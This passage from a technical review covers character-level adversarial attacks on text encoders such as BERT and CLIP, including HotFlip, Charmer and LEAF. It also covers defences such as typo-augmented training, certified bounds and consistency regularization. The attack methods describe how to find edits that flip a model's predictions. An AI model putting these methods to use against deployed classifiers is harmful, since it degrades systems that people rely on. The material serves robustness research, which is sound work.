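The ensemble covered both kinds of damage and had the best average in all three languages. In French it averaged 32.30, compared with 27.40 for gradient-chosen edits alone and 25.20 for Belinkov and Bisk's mixture. It was not trained on keyboard typos as such but scored 29.36 on them, presumably because a keyboard typo is one of the substitutions that can be chosen using gradients. Its score on natural errors is harder to interpret because its training data included natural errors from the same collection.

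### When a tokenizer blocks the gradient

HotFlip requires a model that takes characters as input. In a model with a subword tokenizer, such as BERT, gradients can be computed for the token vectors but not for the characters, because the tokenizer is a discrete procedure with no derivative. Changing *nature* to *natuee* splits the word into *nat*, *ue* and *e*, but the gradient at the original token only describes the effect of moving its vector slightly.

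*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) partly restores the gradient route. Its method lists the single-character variants of a sentence, computes an embedding (a vector representation) of each, and picks the variant z that maximizes

$$g^{\top}\big(E(z)-E(x)\big)$$

where E(x) is the embedding of the original sentence and g is the gradient of the loss at that point. This is HotFlip's score with whole variants in place of single letters, and the training program can reuse a gradient that it has already computed. But the same paper reports that edits which break up a token often move the embedding far from the region around the clean sentence. A first-order estimate is least reliable over such distances.

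Query-based search avoids the problem by running the model on edited texts and comparing the losses directly. Charmer, the 2024 attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, repeats three steps until the prediction changes or the budget runs out:

1. It puts a test character, normally a space, into each possible position in turn, including the gaps between letters, and records the loss. If the position already holds a space, it deletes the space instead.
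2. It keeps the 20 positions with the highest loss.
3. It tries every character and a deletion at those positions, and keeps the edit with the highest loss.

For an average SST-2 sentence and a 27-character alphabet, each round takes 213 runs to choose the positions and 560 to choose the edit. Trying every single-character edit would take 5,964. These 773 runs require far more computation than HotFlip's two passes, but they work with any tokenizer and measure the true loss. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried gradient-based versions of their attack, which performed worse.

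In a later experiment on small character CNNs, Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer with an exhaustive test of all single edits. On AG-News, one model's accuracy was 62.20 per cent under Charmer and 62.07 per cent under the exhaustive test, so Charmer's shortlist missed almost none of the harmful edits.

### Training against characters or against tokens

Charmer let Abad Rocamora and colleagues train BERT on character-level attacks. They compared this with training on TextGrad, an attack that replaces whole tokens with similar ones. They trained each version for one pass through SST-2, with five random starting points, and limited Charmer to one edit. The table gives the success rates of a one-edit character attack and of TextFooler, a token-level attack.

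| Training | Clean accuracy | Character attack success | Token attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| Token-level (TextGrad) | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |
| Character-level (Charmer) | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |

Token-level training raised the success rate of character attacks by 3.32 points, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 4.87 points, so the rise could easily be chance. The training clearly did not help against character edits, and it lowered clean accuracy. Worst-case accuracy works out at about 26 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for standard training.

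Character-level training raised worst-case accuracy to about 69 per cent. This is much higher than HotFlip's 28 per cent on AG-News, but the test was also much easier, because Charmer could make only one edit while HotFlip could change a tenth of the article. The training attack was also as strong as the test attack, which avoided the mismatch that had weakened HotFlip's defence. Character-level training did not help against token attacks, whose success rate stayed at 95 per cent. Replacing a word with a near-synonym usually takes many character edits, so these attacks are very different from those used in training.

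The main obstacle is time, because the number of edits Charmer must try depends on sentence length, which makes it hard to attack many sentences in parallel. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster training attack called LEAF. It tries a space at each of ρ random positions, keeps the position with the highest loss, then tries ρ random characters there. With ρ = 50, it evaluates 100 versions of a sentence regardless of length. With ρ = 1, it makes a random edit.

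When applied to CLIP, which maps images and captions to vectors in a shared space, LEAF trains the text encoder to keep the vector for an edited caption close to the one that the original encoder gave the clean caption. In the robustness test, the encoder classifies AG-News articles under attack by Charmer, which chooses one edit using 20 candidate positions. The table compares attacks used during training on a small CLIP model.

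| Training attack | Accuracy under attack | Seconds per batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Charmer, 20 positions | 60.17% | 118.19 |
| Charmer, 1 position | 60.20% | 15.17 |
| LEAF, ρ = 50 | 59.80% | 3.23 |
| LEAF, ρ = 20 | 58.30% | 1.83 |

LEAF with ρ = 50 was 37 times faster than the full Charmer attack and lost less than half a point. A training attack can therefore be much weaker than the test attack without making the model much more vulnerable, at least when the attacker can make only one edit. This is compatible with the HotFlip result, because HotFlip's test attacker could combine many edits and its training attack was worst at choosing combinations.

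Training on edits found by search still works better than training on random ones. On a larger CLIP model, random edits raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, from 44.5 per cent, and LEAF with ρ = 50 raised it by 18.7 points. Random edits thus achieved about half of the gain, compared with less than a tenth on AG-News with HotFlip. The number of permitted edits probably explains much of this difference, since random training prepares a model better for one bad edit than for twenty coordinated ones, but the models and training objectives also differ.

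The robustness also carried over to attacks with more edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained with one edit and tested with up to five. The LEAF-trained model had the highest accuracy at every number of edits, while the original CLIP model's accuracy was close to zero from four edits on. The researchers also found that the training attack should not be allowed to create new English words. Without this rule, image recognition accuracy fell from 74.7 per cent before the text training to 65.5 per cent, presumably because the encoder learned to ignore differences between real words.

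### Training with guarantees

All these results depend on how strong the test attack is. A robustness guarantee avoids this dependence, but it requires a bound on how much one edit can change the correct class's score lead over another class. LipsLev, the method in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, computes such a bound for convolutional classifiers and trains them to keep it small.

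The bound follows an edit through the network. For a classifier with l convolutional layers,

$$G=\lVert w_y-w_{\hat y}\rVert\;\cdot\;\prod_{j=1}^{l} M\big(K^{(j)}\big)\;\cdot\;M(E)$$

M(E) is the largest change that one edit can make to the sequence of letter vectors. It is at most the length of the longest letter vector for an insertion or deletion, and at most the largest distance between two letter vectors for a substitution. In a convolution, the change affects every window that contains the edited letter. M(K^(j)) limits how much layer j can amplify the change, and equals the sum of the sizes of the layer's weight matrices over the positions in the window. The first factor measures how strongly the final layer distinguishes the correct class y from the other class ŷ.

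Insertions and deletions shift all the letters after them, so comparing the two sequences position by position would make a small edit look like a large change. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead use a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and substituting one vector for another adds the distance between them. Vectors that shift but are otherwise unchanged add nothing.

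Ordinary training makes G far too large to be useful. On SST-2, a convolutional classifier with 87.2 per cent clean accuracy had a G of 129, and the method could not guarantee a single prediction. LipsLev therefore divides the output of each layer by that layer's bound during training, which keeps G at or below 1. If the correct class then leads by 2.4, two edits cannot overturn it. Adding G to the loss as a penalty was less successful, producing either classifiers that almost always gave the same answer or accurate ones with almost no guarantees.

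The guarantees understate the model's robustness. On AG-News, a LipsLev-trained model with 74.80 per cent clean accuracy withstood every possible one-character edit on 62.07 per cent of the articles, but the proof covered only 38.80 per cent. At two edits, Charmer reduced accuracy to 46.47 per cent, while the guaranteed share was 13.93 per cent. The guarantees are loose because G has to hold for every possible text and assumes the worst case at each layer, and these worst cases rarely all occur together. The gap was smaller on a dataset of long fake-news articles, where LipsLev guaranteed 75.33 per cent at two edits and accuracy under attack was 79.33 per cent. In longer texts, one letter usually has less influence on the total.

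LipsLev checked an AG-News article in about a hundredth of a second, while trying every possible single edit took 29 seconds. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also extended interval bound propagation, which Huang and colleagues had used for substitutions, to insertions and deletions. It sometimes gave stronger guarantees than LipsLev. For one SST-2 model, it guaranteed 33.94 per cent accuracy at one edit, compared with 14.68 per cent for LipsLev. But it was as slow as trying every edit and could not handle two edits.

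None of this yet applies to BERT or large language models. A bound would have to cover the tokenizer, where changing one letter can change several tokens, and standard transformers have no finite limit on how much they can amplify a change in their input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of such bounds, presents LipsLev as a way to certify text classifiers under edit distance, but the classifiers it describes are convolutional.

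## Does fine-tuning on typos make BERT-type encoders robust?

BERT and similar encoders are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden tokens in a huge collection of mostly clean text. In fine-tuning, researchers add a small output layer and continue training on labelled examples of one task, often for only a few passes. Fine-tuning takes much less compute, so most attempts to make encoders robust add typos at this stage.

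### Losses after clean fine-tuning

An encoder fine-tuned only on clean examples copes with a few typos but not with many. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT on 24,000 clean examples of each task and added typos to the test text with MulTypo, the keyboard-based generator. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.3 per cent to 89.9 with typos in 5 per cent of the words, and to 73.5 with typos in 40 per cent. On MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, it fell from 76.2 per cent to 73.7 and 58.1 at the same typo rates.

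Question answering seems to be more fragile. *Adv-BERT* tested BERT on SQuAD, where the model marks the answer to a question in a passage. One typo in a randomly chosen word of the question lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 80.4 to 35.6 per cent. One typo in the word with the largest gradient lowered it to 23.6 per cent. A question has few words, and the model may need most of them to find the answer.

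These figures probably overstate the harm from accidental typos. In the pseudocode in *Adv-BERT*, the program tries several typos in the chosen word and keeps the most harmful, even when it chose the word at random. The SST results are consistent with this. Ten typos in randomly chosen words lowered accuracy to 39.3 per cent, and typos picked without any search should rarely push a two-class classifier that far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

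### Choosing the typos

Fine-tuning on typos minimizes the same expected loss as other noise-augmented training. The experimenter has to choose the noise distribution, which determines which words change and how, and the probability p of adding typos to a text, which determines how much text stays clean.

Zhuang and Zuccon (2021), in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, add a typo to a search query with probability p = 1/2 each time it comes up in training. The program picks one word of more than three letters and makes one edit, which is equally likely to be a random insertion, a random deletion, a random substitution, a swap of neighbouring letters, or a substitution from a neighbouring key. Queries in their data have about six keywords, so a misspelled query has roughly one keyword in six wrong. The model still trains on correct queries, and each typo is generated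 afresh.

Other training methods use different sources of errors. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) combines random edits and keyboard typos with common misspellings from a dictionary, such as *comittee*. The dictionary makes the errors more like the ones people make, but only for the words it lists.

### What the training recovers

Zhuang and Zuccon tested their training method on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with about 503,000 training queries. Their dense retriever uses BERT to turn the query and every passage into vectors, then returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. It computes the passage vectors in advance, so a typo in the query changes only the query's vector. A second system, the re-ranker, processes the query together with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages by relevance.

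The score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR@10). A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to 1/10 if it is tenth, and 0 if no relevant passage is in the top ten. The table gives the average over 6,980 test queries, first as written and then with one typo in each. BM25, included for comparison, is an older method that matches exact words.

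| System | Original queries | One typo per query | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.187 | 0.120 | 36% |
| Retriever, clean training | 0.296 | 0.141 | 52% |
| Retriever, typo training | 0.300 | 0.219 | 27% |
| Re-ranker, clean training | 0.379 | 0.250 | 34% |
| Re-ranker, typo training | 0.374 | 0.289 | 23% |

Typo training recovered half of what the retriever had lost and 30 per cent of what the re-ranker had lost. The small changes on the original queries were not statistically significant. All five kinds of typo did similar damage, and training helped about equally with each.

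The clean-trained retriever lost a larger share of its score than BM25 did. BM25 fails to match the misspelled word but still uses the others. A dense retriever mixes the fragments of the misspelled word into the vector for the whole query, which can make it match the wrong passages. The re-ranker may be less affected because it also takes the passage as input and can compare the fragments with the words in it. But it can only reorder what the retriever returns. The clean-trained retriever's list of 1,000 passages contained 94.0 per cent of the relevant ones for original queries and 71.2 per cent for misspelled ones. Typo training raised the share for misspelled queries to 85.7 per cent.

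The same programs made the training and test typos, so these results are weak evidence about real errors. Zhuang and Zuccon give one real example, the query *sydeny climate*. The retriever trained on clean text did not return the relevant passage in its top 1,000. The typo-trained one ranked it 127th, which is an improvement but still too low for most people to see.

Eger and Benz's natural language inference experiment used different types of noise in training and testing. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on keyboard typos recovered about a third of the accuracy lost to natural misspellings.

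*Noisy Text Data* reports less encouraging results. Its experiments replaced a fixed share of characters in both the training and test text with those on neighbouring keys. This corresponds to p = 1, with no clean copy. BERT's scores still fell steeply, even though it trained on text with as many typos as the test text. The table gives F1 for two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, and the correlation with human judgements for STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are.

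| Characters replaced | IMDB | SST-2 | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 15% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

If each letter has even a 10 per cent chance of replacement, a five-letter word has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent chance of at least one error. With a similar share of words misspelled, Tang and colleagues' clean-trained BERT still classified 73.5 per cent of SST-2 correctly. The two papers use different metrics and kinds of typo, but comparing them gives no sign that training on noise helped in *Noisy Text Data*. That paper includes no test of a clean-trained model on the same noisy text, which would show the effect directly.

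On IMDB, BERT scored below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. This suggests that fine-tuning at high noise levels failed to teach the task at all. The training text contained no correct spellings, so the model had little to help it connect the fragments with the words it had learned in pretraining. Keeping half the examples clean, as Zhuang and Zuccon did, would avoid this problem.

### When an attacker picks the typo

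The gains shrink or disappear when an attacker chooses the edit. For example, Pruthi and colleagues' BERT became slightly less accurate under the worst single edit after fine-tuning on random misspellings.

One reason is that most random typos do little harm, so the model learns little from training on them. In *Adv-BERT*, ten typos in the words with the smallest gradients lowered accuracy on SST by only 9 points, much less than a single typo in the word with the largest gradient did. Zhuang and Zuccon similarly found that the search queries most harmed by typos often had them in words essential to the query's meaning, while about 300 queries did better with a typo, generally because it fell on an unimportant word.

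The other reason is the number of possible typos. Suppose the classification of a ten-word review depends on the word *beautiful*. There are 502 ways to make a single edit to that word: 225 substitutions of one letter, 260 insertions, 9 deletions and 8 swaps of neighbouring letters. If the training program misspells half the texts and picks a word at random, it damages *beautiful* once in every 20 readings of the review. If all 502 edits are equally likely, it produces any particular one about once in 10,000 readings. Training can still help with misspellings the model has not seen, because many misspellings share fragments. But a model that learned to handle 99 per cent of the 502 would still fail on about five, and an attacker would need to find only one of those.

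Random training can still help against an attacker limited to one edit, as it did for CLIP's text encoder.

### Altered text in pretraining

An encoder learns its vectors for word fragments mainly during pretraining. A fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples can include only a few misspellings of each word, while pretraining data could include far more. Zhuang (2023), in *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval*, argues that retrievers fail on misspelled queries because they are trained on clean, well-edited text in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and proposes adding typos to pretraining. The drawback is that an experimenter has to repeat or extend the stage of training that uses the most compute. Testing whether this is worthwhile would require a comparison with fine-tuning on the same kinds of typo.

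Typoglycemia is the popular name for people's ability to read words with jumbled inner letters. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo pretrained three small BERT models from scratch on English Wikipedia. The first was trained on the original text. The second was trained on text in which the inner letters of every word of four or more letters were sorted alphabetically, and the third on text in which all the letters of those words were sorted.

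Sorting makes a model immune to shuffled letters if the program also sorts the text it receives after training. *Nature* becomes *nartue*, and so do the typos *nautre* and *ntaure*. A wrong letter still changes the result. For example, *natuee* becomes *naetue*. Sorting can also make different words identical, such as *form* and *from*, as can Belinkov and Bisk's meanChar model, which ignores letter order.

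Sperduti and Moreo found that such collisions are rare in English. Of about 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, 1,372 become identical to another word after inner sorting, and 13,904 do after full sorting. Context usually makes clear which word the writer meant. When they hid such words in otherwise clean sentences, an ordinary BERT preferred the right candidate about 97 per cent of the time under both kinds of sorting. They did not compare this with always choosing the more common word, which would also do well for pairs like *from* and *form*. For *spectre*, which inner sorting merges with *sceptre*, BERT was right only 39 per cent of the time.

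They then fine-tuned the three models on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks. The table gives the average over eight tasks and the score on CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Pretraining text | Steps | GLUE average | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 million | 0.712 | 0.195 |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.5 million | 0.675 | 0.106 |
| Inner letters sorted | 2 million | 0.709 | 0.138 |
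| All letters sorted | 0.5 million | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| All letters sorted | 2 million | 0.694 | 0.083 |

The model trained on text with sorted inner letters almost caught up with the original, but only after four times as many steps, and the original might also have improved with longer training. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that inner sorting preserves most of the information and full sorting loses some. The evidence for this distinction is weak, because at half a million steps the fully sorted model was ahead of the inner-sorted one, even though its text contains less information. Chance differences between training runs may be as large as the effect.

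The experiment also provides little evidence about typos. Each word always has the same sorted form, and each model had its own tokenizer trained on the sorted text, so frequent sorted words became ordinary tokens. For the model, the text is closer to a consistent code than to noisy English. Sperduti and Moreo did not test the models on misspelled input.

### Encoders that read letters or images

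A different remedy is to change how the encoder receives text. Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, traced much of the retrieval loss to the tokenizer, which splits *infromation* into four fragments. They misspelled one word in each of 6,975 queries averaging seven tokens. In about three quarters of the queries, the typo changed two or three tokens. The more tokens it changed, the more the retriever's score fell.

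Replacing the tokenizer just before fine-tuning does not work. When *Noisy Text Data* replaced BERT's WordPiece units with whole words, the model's STS-B score on clean text fell from 0.89 to 0.69. With strings of up to six letters, it fell to 0.73. BERT has no vectors for most of the new units and treats them as unknown words, so it needs to be pretrained again with the new tokenizer.

CharacterBERT is a version of BERT with such pretraining. It replaces the tokenizer with a character CNN, so *infromation* remains a single unit. Zhuang and Zuccon found that a retriever based on CharacterBERT handled typos better than one based on BERT and did as well on correct queries, but it still did considerably worse on misspelled queries than on correct ones. They narrowed this gap with self-teaching, which trains the model to score passages for a misspelled query as it does for the correct one. CharacterBERT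 with self-teaching did better than BERT with typo-augmented training. Training on typos therefore still helps an encoder that reads letters, although this result does not separate the effect of the misspelled queries from that of the additional training term. The tests included synthetic misspelled queries and 60 real ones from a search engine's log.

PIXEL has no vocabulary. It draws the text as an image and cuts it into small patches. In pretraining, it learns to reconstruct hidden patches, using much the same English text as BERT. A typo changes how a patch or two looks but hardly affects the number of patches. When Tang and colleagues misspelled 40 per cent of the words, BERT's input grew by about 30 per cent because the misspelled words split into more fragments, while PIXEL's shrank by about 1 per cent.

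The table gives the accuracy of three encoders after fine-tuning on clean text, in per cent.

| Words misspelled | BERT, SST-2 | RoBERTa, SST-2 | PIXEL, SST-2 | BERT, MNLI | RoBERTa, MNLI | PIXEL, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3 | 93.9 | 85.5 | 76.2 | 83.2 | 62.2 |
| 5% | 89.9 | 93.3 | 85.2 | 73.7 | 81.2 | 60.9 |
| 10% | 87.5 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 69.0 | 77.4 | 61.1 |
| 20% | 84.2 | 89.0 | 81.7 | 65.5 | 72.8 | 60.5 |
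| 40% | 73.5 | 86.1 | 82.6 | 58.1 | 67.2 | 57.8 |

PIXEL loses much less accuracy to typos than the other two, but it is less accurate on clean text. It beats BERT in only one of the eight noisy conditions, SST-2 with 40 per cent of the words misspelled, and it never beats RoBERTa. RoBERTa uses subwords too, so an encoder can be considerably more robust than BERT and still use a subword tokenizer. Tang and colleagues note that the models differ in architecture, training data and training objective, so the way they process text may not explain all of the differences.

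PIXEL is also harder to fine-tune. With 2,000 training examples, it reached 65.9 per cent on SST-2, compared with BERT's 89.9. On MNLI, nine of ten PIXEL runs succeeded at one learning rate (the size of the training steps), but none did when Tang and colleagues raised the rate by a quarter. All of BERT's runs succeeded at both rates.

Tang and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the models on typos, so whether noise training would help PIXEL remains untested. PIXEL has less to gain than BERT, since typos in 40 per cent of the words lowered its score by only about 3 points on SST-2 and 4 on MNLI, while BERT lost almost 19 points on SST-2. If noise training recovered half of that loss, as it did for the dense retriever, BERT would reach about 83 per cent, the same as PIXEL without noise training, and would probably remain well ahead on clean text.

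## Does it help to tie the outputs for clean and misspelled text together?

Noise-augmented training pairs a misspelled text x′ with the correct answer y and penalizes the model for getting it wrong. Consistency regularization instead penalizes the model for treating x′ differently from the clean text x:

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)+\lambda\,D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary task loss on the clean text. D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and λ sets how much that difference counts. Since D does not involve y, it also works on unlabelled text, which is much easier to collect. The task loss is still necessary, because a model could make D zero by giving the same output for every text.

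### Kullback–Leibler divergence

When the outputs are probabilities, D is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same classes, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 90 per cent chance of being positive, and only 60 per cent after a typo. If p is the clean output and q the misspelled one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q), using natural logarithms, is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Swapping them changes the result, as KL(q‖p) is 0.311. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by averaging the divergences of p and q from their midpoint, which gives 0.063.

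If the review is positive, augmentation's loss on the misspelled version is −log 0.6 = 0.511. This is also a KL divergence, from a distribution that gives the correct class 100 per cent. The two methods therefore differ only in their target for the misspelled text, which is the true label in augmentation and the model's own output on the clean text in consistency regularization.

The choice of target matters when the model is wrong. If the review is negative, augmentation's loss rises to 0.916 and moves the model away from its mistake, while the consistency term stays at 0.226 and moves the prediction for the misspelled version towards the same mistake. On training texts that the model already classifies correctly and confidently, the two targets are almost the same, so the methods will probably give similar results.

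### Two losses on the same noisy text

In *NAT*, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020) compared the two methods on finding names of people, places and organizations in English and German text. For each training sentence, a program made a misspelled copy at a noise rate of 10 per cent, with insertions, deletions and substitutions equally likely. Both methods used the ordinary loss on the clean sentence. Augmentation added the same loss on the misspelled copy. The consistency method, which they call stability training, instead added the KL divergence between the model's outputs for the clean and misspelled versions of each word. Both added terms had a weight of 1.

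The experiments covered eight combinations of a dataset and a word representation, such as BERT. The table gives the average F1 over all eight on test text with synthetic errors.

| Test errors | Clean training | Augmentation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning errors | 65.7 | 76.1 | 75.3 |
| Belinkov and Bisk's misspellings | 70.7 | 79.0 | 77.4 |
| Misspellings based on Facebook queries | 78.0 | 84.4 | 83.7 |

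Consistency training achieved most of augmentation's gain but did slightly worse. Augmentation scored higher in 20 of the 24 comparisons, though in one of those the difference was only a hundredth of a point. Both methods used one misspelled copy of each sentence, so the amount of noisy text cannot explain the difference.

The comparison may be a little unfair to the consistency method. The method compared the scores for each word separately, while the model's last layer chooses the labels for the whole sentence jointly. Namysl and colleagues also chose the weight of the consistency term fairly arbitrarily, although weights between 0.5 and 2 all worked well. In their 2021 experiments with a learned error generator, they again found that augmentation generally did better.

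### Matching word vectors

Instead of comparing final outputs, a training program can compare the vectors inside the network. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Character-Level Word Embedding and Adversarial Stability Training to Defend Adversarial Text*, did this for a news classifier with a character CNN. They made one random edit in every word of the training text and penalized the squared distance between the vectors e(w_i) and e(w_i′) of each word and its misspelling:

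$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert e(w_i)-e(w_i')\big\rVert^2$$

They tested this term on AG-News, whose articles average 47 words, with and without the ordinary label loss on the misspelled text. Their attack ranked the words by gradient and made a random edit to each in turn, starting with the most important, until the total edit distance reached 30. A separate test replaced every word that appeared in a table of 38,373 natural misspellings.

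| Terms added to the clean loss | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on natural misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.99% | 87.88% |
| Matching word vectors | 76.04% | 88.25% |
| Labels on misspelled text | 84.44% | 89.39% |
| Both | 84.34% | 89.45% |

Training with labels on the misspelled text added 13 points under attack, and matching the vectors for clean and misspelled text added 5. Adding the matching term to the labels made no meaningful difference. This comparison is a useful control because both versions trained on the same kind and amount of noise.

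The matching term was probably weaker because it trains only the part of the network that builds word vectors. The classifier above that part isn't trained on labeled misspelled text, so it never learns to handle the remaining differences between clean and misspelled vectors. No method could improve much on natural misspellings, because even the model trained without noise lost only 4 points.

### Self-teaching for search queries

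Consistency training looks better in retrieval. A dense retriever can turn a query's similarity scores into probabilities over a set of candidate passages. Zhuang and Zuccon trained the retriever to give a misspelled query q′ the same probabilities as the correct query q:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log s_q(p^+)+\mathrm{KL}\big(s_{q'}\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(s_q)\big)$$

Here s_q and s_q′ are the two sets of probabilities, and p⁺ is the relevant passage. The stop-gradient function, sg, treats the clean query's probabilities as fixed, so the KL term can pull the misspelled query's probabilities towards them without directly changing the clean query's. Zhuang and Zuccon call the method self-teaching because the same model supplies the target and learns from it.

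On MS MARCO queries with one synthetic typo each, the BERT retriever's MRR@10 was 0.228 with self-teaching and 0.215 with augmentation, a statistically significant difference. With CharacterBERT, self-teaching raised MRR@10 from 0.251 to 0.263, which was not significant, but the share of relevant passages in the top 1,000 improved significantly. Self-teaching also scored higher on the 60 real misspelled queries, but none of those differences were significant.

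However, self-teaching misspells every query at every step, while Zhuang and Zuccon's augmentation misspells only about half of them, so some of the gain may come from training on more typos.

### Pushing other queries away

Contrastive alignment pulls a query's vector towards that of its misspelled version and pushes it away from those of other queries. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,q')}}{e^{s(q,q')}+\sum_j e^{s(q,q_j)}}$$

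where s is the similarity of two vectors and the q_j are other queries in the batch. Suppose q has a similarity of 5 to its misspelled version and 3 to one other query. The loss is then log(1 + e^(3−5)) = 0.127. If the model gave all three queries the same vector, simple matching would have no loss at all, but the contrastive loss would be log 2 = 0.693.

*Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* tested this loss with each word misspelled with a probability of 0.2. On misspelled MS MARCO questions, the retriever scored 0.151 after clean training, 0.194 with contrastive alignment, 0.220 with augmentation and 0.228 with both. Alignment alone did worse than augmentation even though it used a misspelled version of every question, while augmentation used one only about half the time. The small gain from combining them is harder to interpret because combined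 training also used more misspelled questions than augmentation alone.

Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, retrained these methods in a common setting and added their own, dual self-teaching. It applies self-teaching both to which passages match a query and to which queries match a passage. The second part separates a query from others in the batch, much as contrastive alignment does. The table gives the results for BERT on misspelled queries. The score for the 60 real queries, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are ranked first.

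| Training | MS MARCO, synthetic typos (MRR@10) | Real misspelled queries (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.143 | 0.276 |
| Augmentation | 0.227 | 0.398 |
| Augmentation and contrastive alignment | 0.234 | 0.387 |
| Self-teaching | 0.237 | 0.392 |
| Dual self-teaching | 0.260 | 0.432 |

Self-teaching still beat augmentation on synthetic typos, but augmentation was slightly ahead on the real queries. With only 60 queries, neither result shows which method is better. Dual self-teaching did best on both, but it trained on 40 misspelled versions of each query instead of one.

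### A better loss or more typos?

Two further experiments by Tasawong and colleagues help to separate the effect of the loss from the number of typos. They trained dual self-teaching with different numbers of misspelled versions, and they trained with 40 versions after removing the second direction, which leaves ordinary self-teaching. The MRR@10 scores on misspelled queries were:

| Training | One misspelled version | 40 misspelled versions |
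|---|---|---|
| Self-teaching | 0.237 | 0.249 |
| Dual self-teaching | 0.251 | 0.260 |

The second direction added 0.014 with one version and 0.011 with 40, so its benefit does not depend on extra typos. Using 40 versions instead of one added about as much as the second direction did. The results don't include augmentation with 40 versions, which would show whether the consistency term works better than labels when both methods train on the same typos.

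In *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024) tested contrastive alignment with one misspelled version at each step, drawn from a set of 40, and with all 40 at once. Using all 40 raised the score only from 0.170 to 0.178. They also changed dual self-teaching so that the model treated misspelled queries, as well as the correctly spelled one, as right answers when matching queries to a passage. This change left the score at 0.251 with one misspelled version and raised it from 0.259 to 0.261 with 40. As in the news experiment, a model that already learns from misspelled text through one of these losses seems to gain little from the other.

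If self-teaching really is better than augmentation for retrieval, the reason may be that the labels are sparse. MS MARCO has about one labelled passage per query, and some of the other candidates may be relevant too. The model's probabilities for the clean query rank all the candidates, so they contain information that the label lacks. In named entity recognition, every word has a label, so the model's own output adds less.

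### The cost of the second pass

A consistency term requires the model to process both x and x′, so each step takes an extra forward pass compared with clean training or with augmentation that replaces some of the clean texts. Namysl and colleagues' augmentation also uses both versions, so it needs the same extra pass. In retrieval, extra misspelled versions add fairly little computation, because a query is short and all its versions share the same passages. Tasawong and colleagues' training time rose from 18 hours with one misspelled version to 20 hours with 10 and 31 hours with 40. Their model scored 0.258 with 10 versions, close to the 0.260 it scored with 40.

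Another option is to align the vectors after the retriever's normal training. *Noise-robust Dense Retrieval Via Contrastive Alignment Post Training* reports that this has a similar effect to augmentation without its overhead.

Researchers have also applied consistency training to large language models, but mostly for purposes other than handling misspellings. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to make a model respond similarly to differently worded versions of the same prompt. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a KL term to reduce false statements. Sperduti and Moreo note a lack of new methods against misspellings since large language models appeared, and attribute it to the high cost of experimenting with such models.

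### When similar words should stay different

A consistency term can also teach a model to ignore real differences. Deleting one letter turns both *form* and *from* into *fom*. If the model must give *fom* the same output as both words, it must also give *form* and *from* the same output. Training on labeled misspellings creates a conflict over *fom* too, but it does not require the outputs for the clean words to match. A stop-gradient reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the same parameters process all three words.

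Tying the outputs for clean and misspelled text together can hurt performance. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a CLIP text encoder to match edited captions to clean ones, image recognition suffered if the training edits could produce other English words.

A model could also reduce the alignment loss by ignoring any word it does not recognize. To test for this, *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* removed the misspelled words from the questions and gave the rest to the clean-trained retriever. The retriever trained with augmentation and contrastive alignment did better on the misspelled questions, so it had learned more than to skip misspelled words. Its advantage was small for unimportant words and grew with the importance of the misspelled word.

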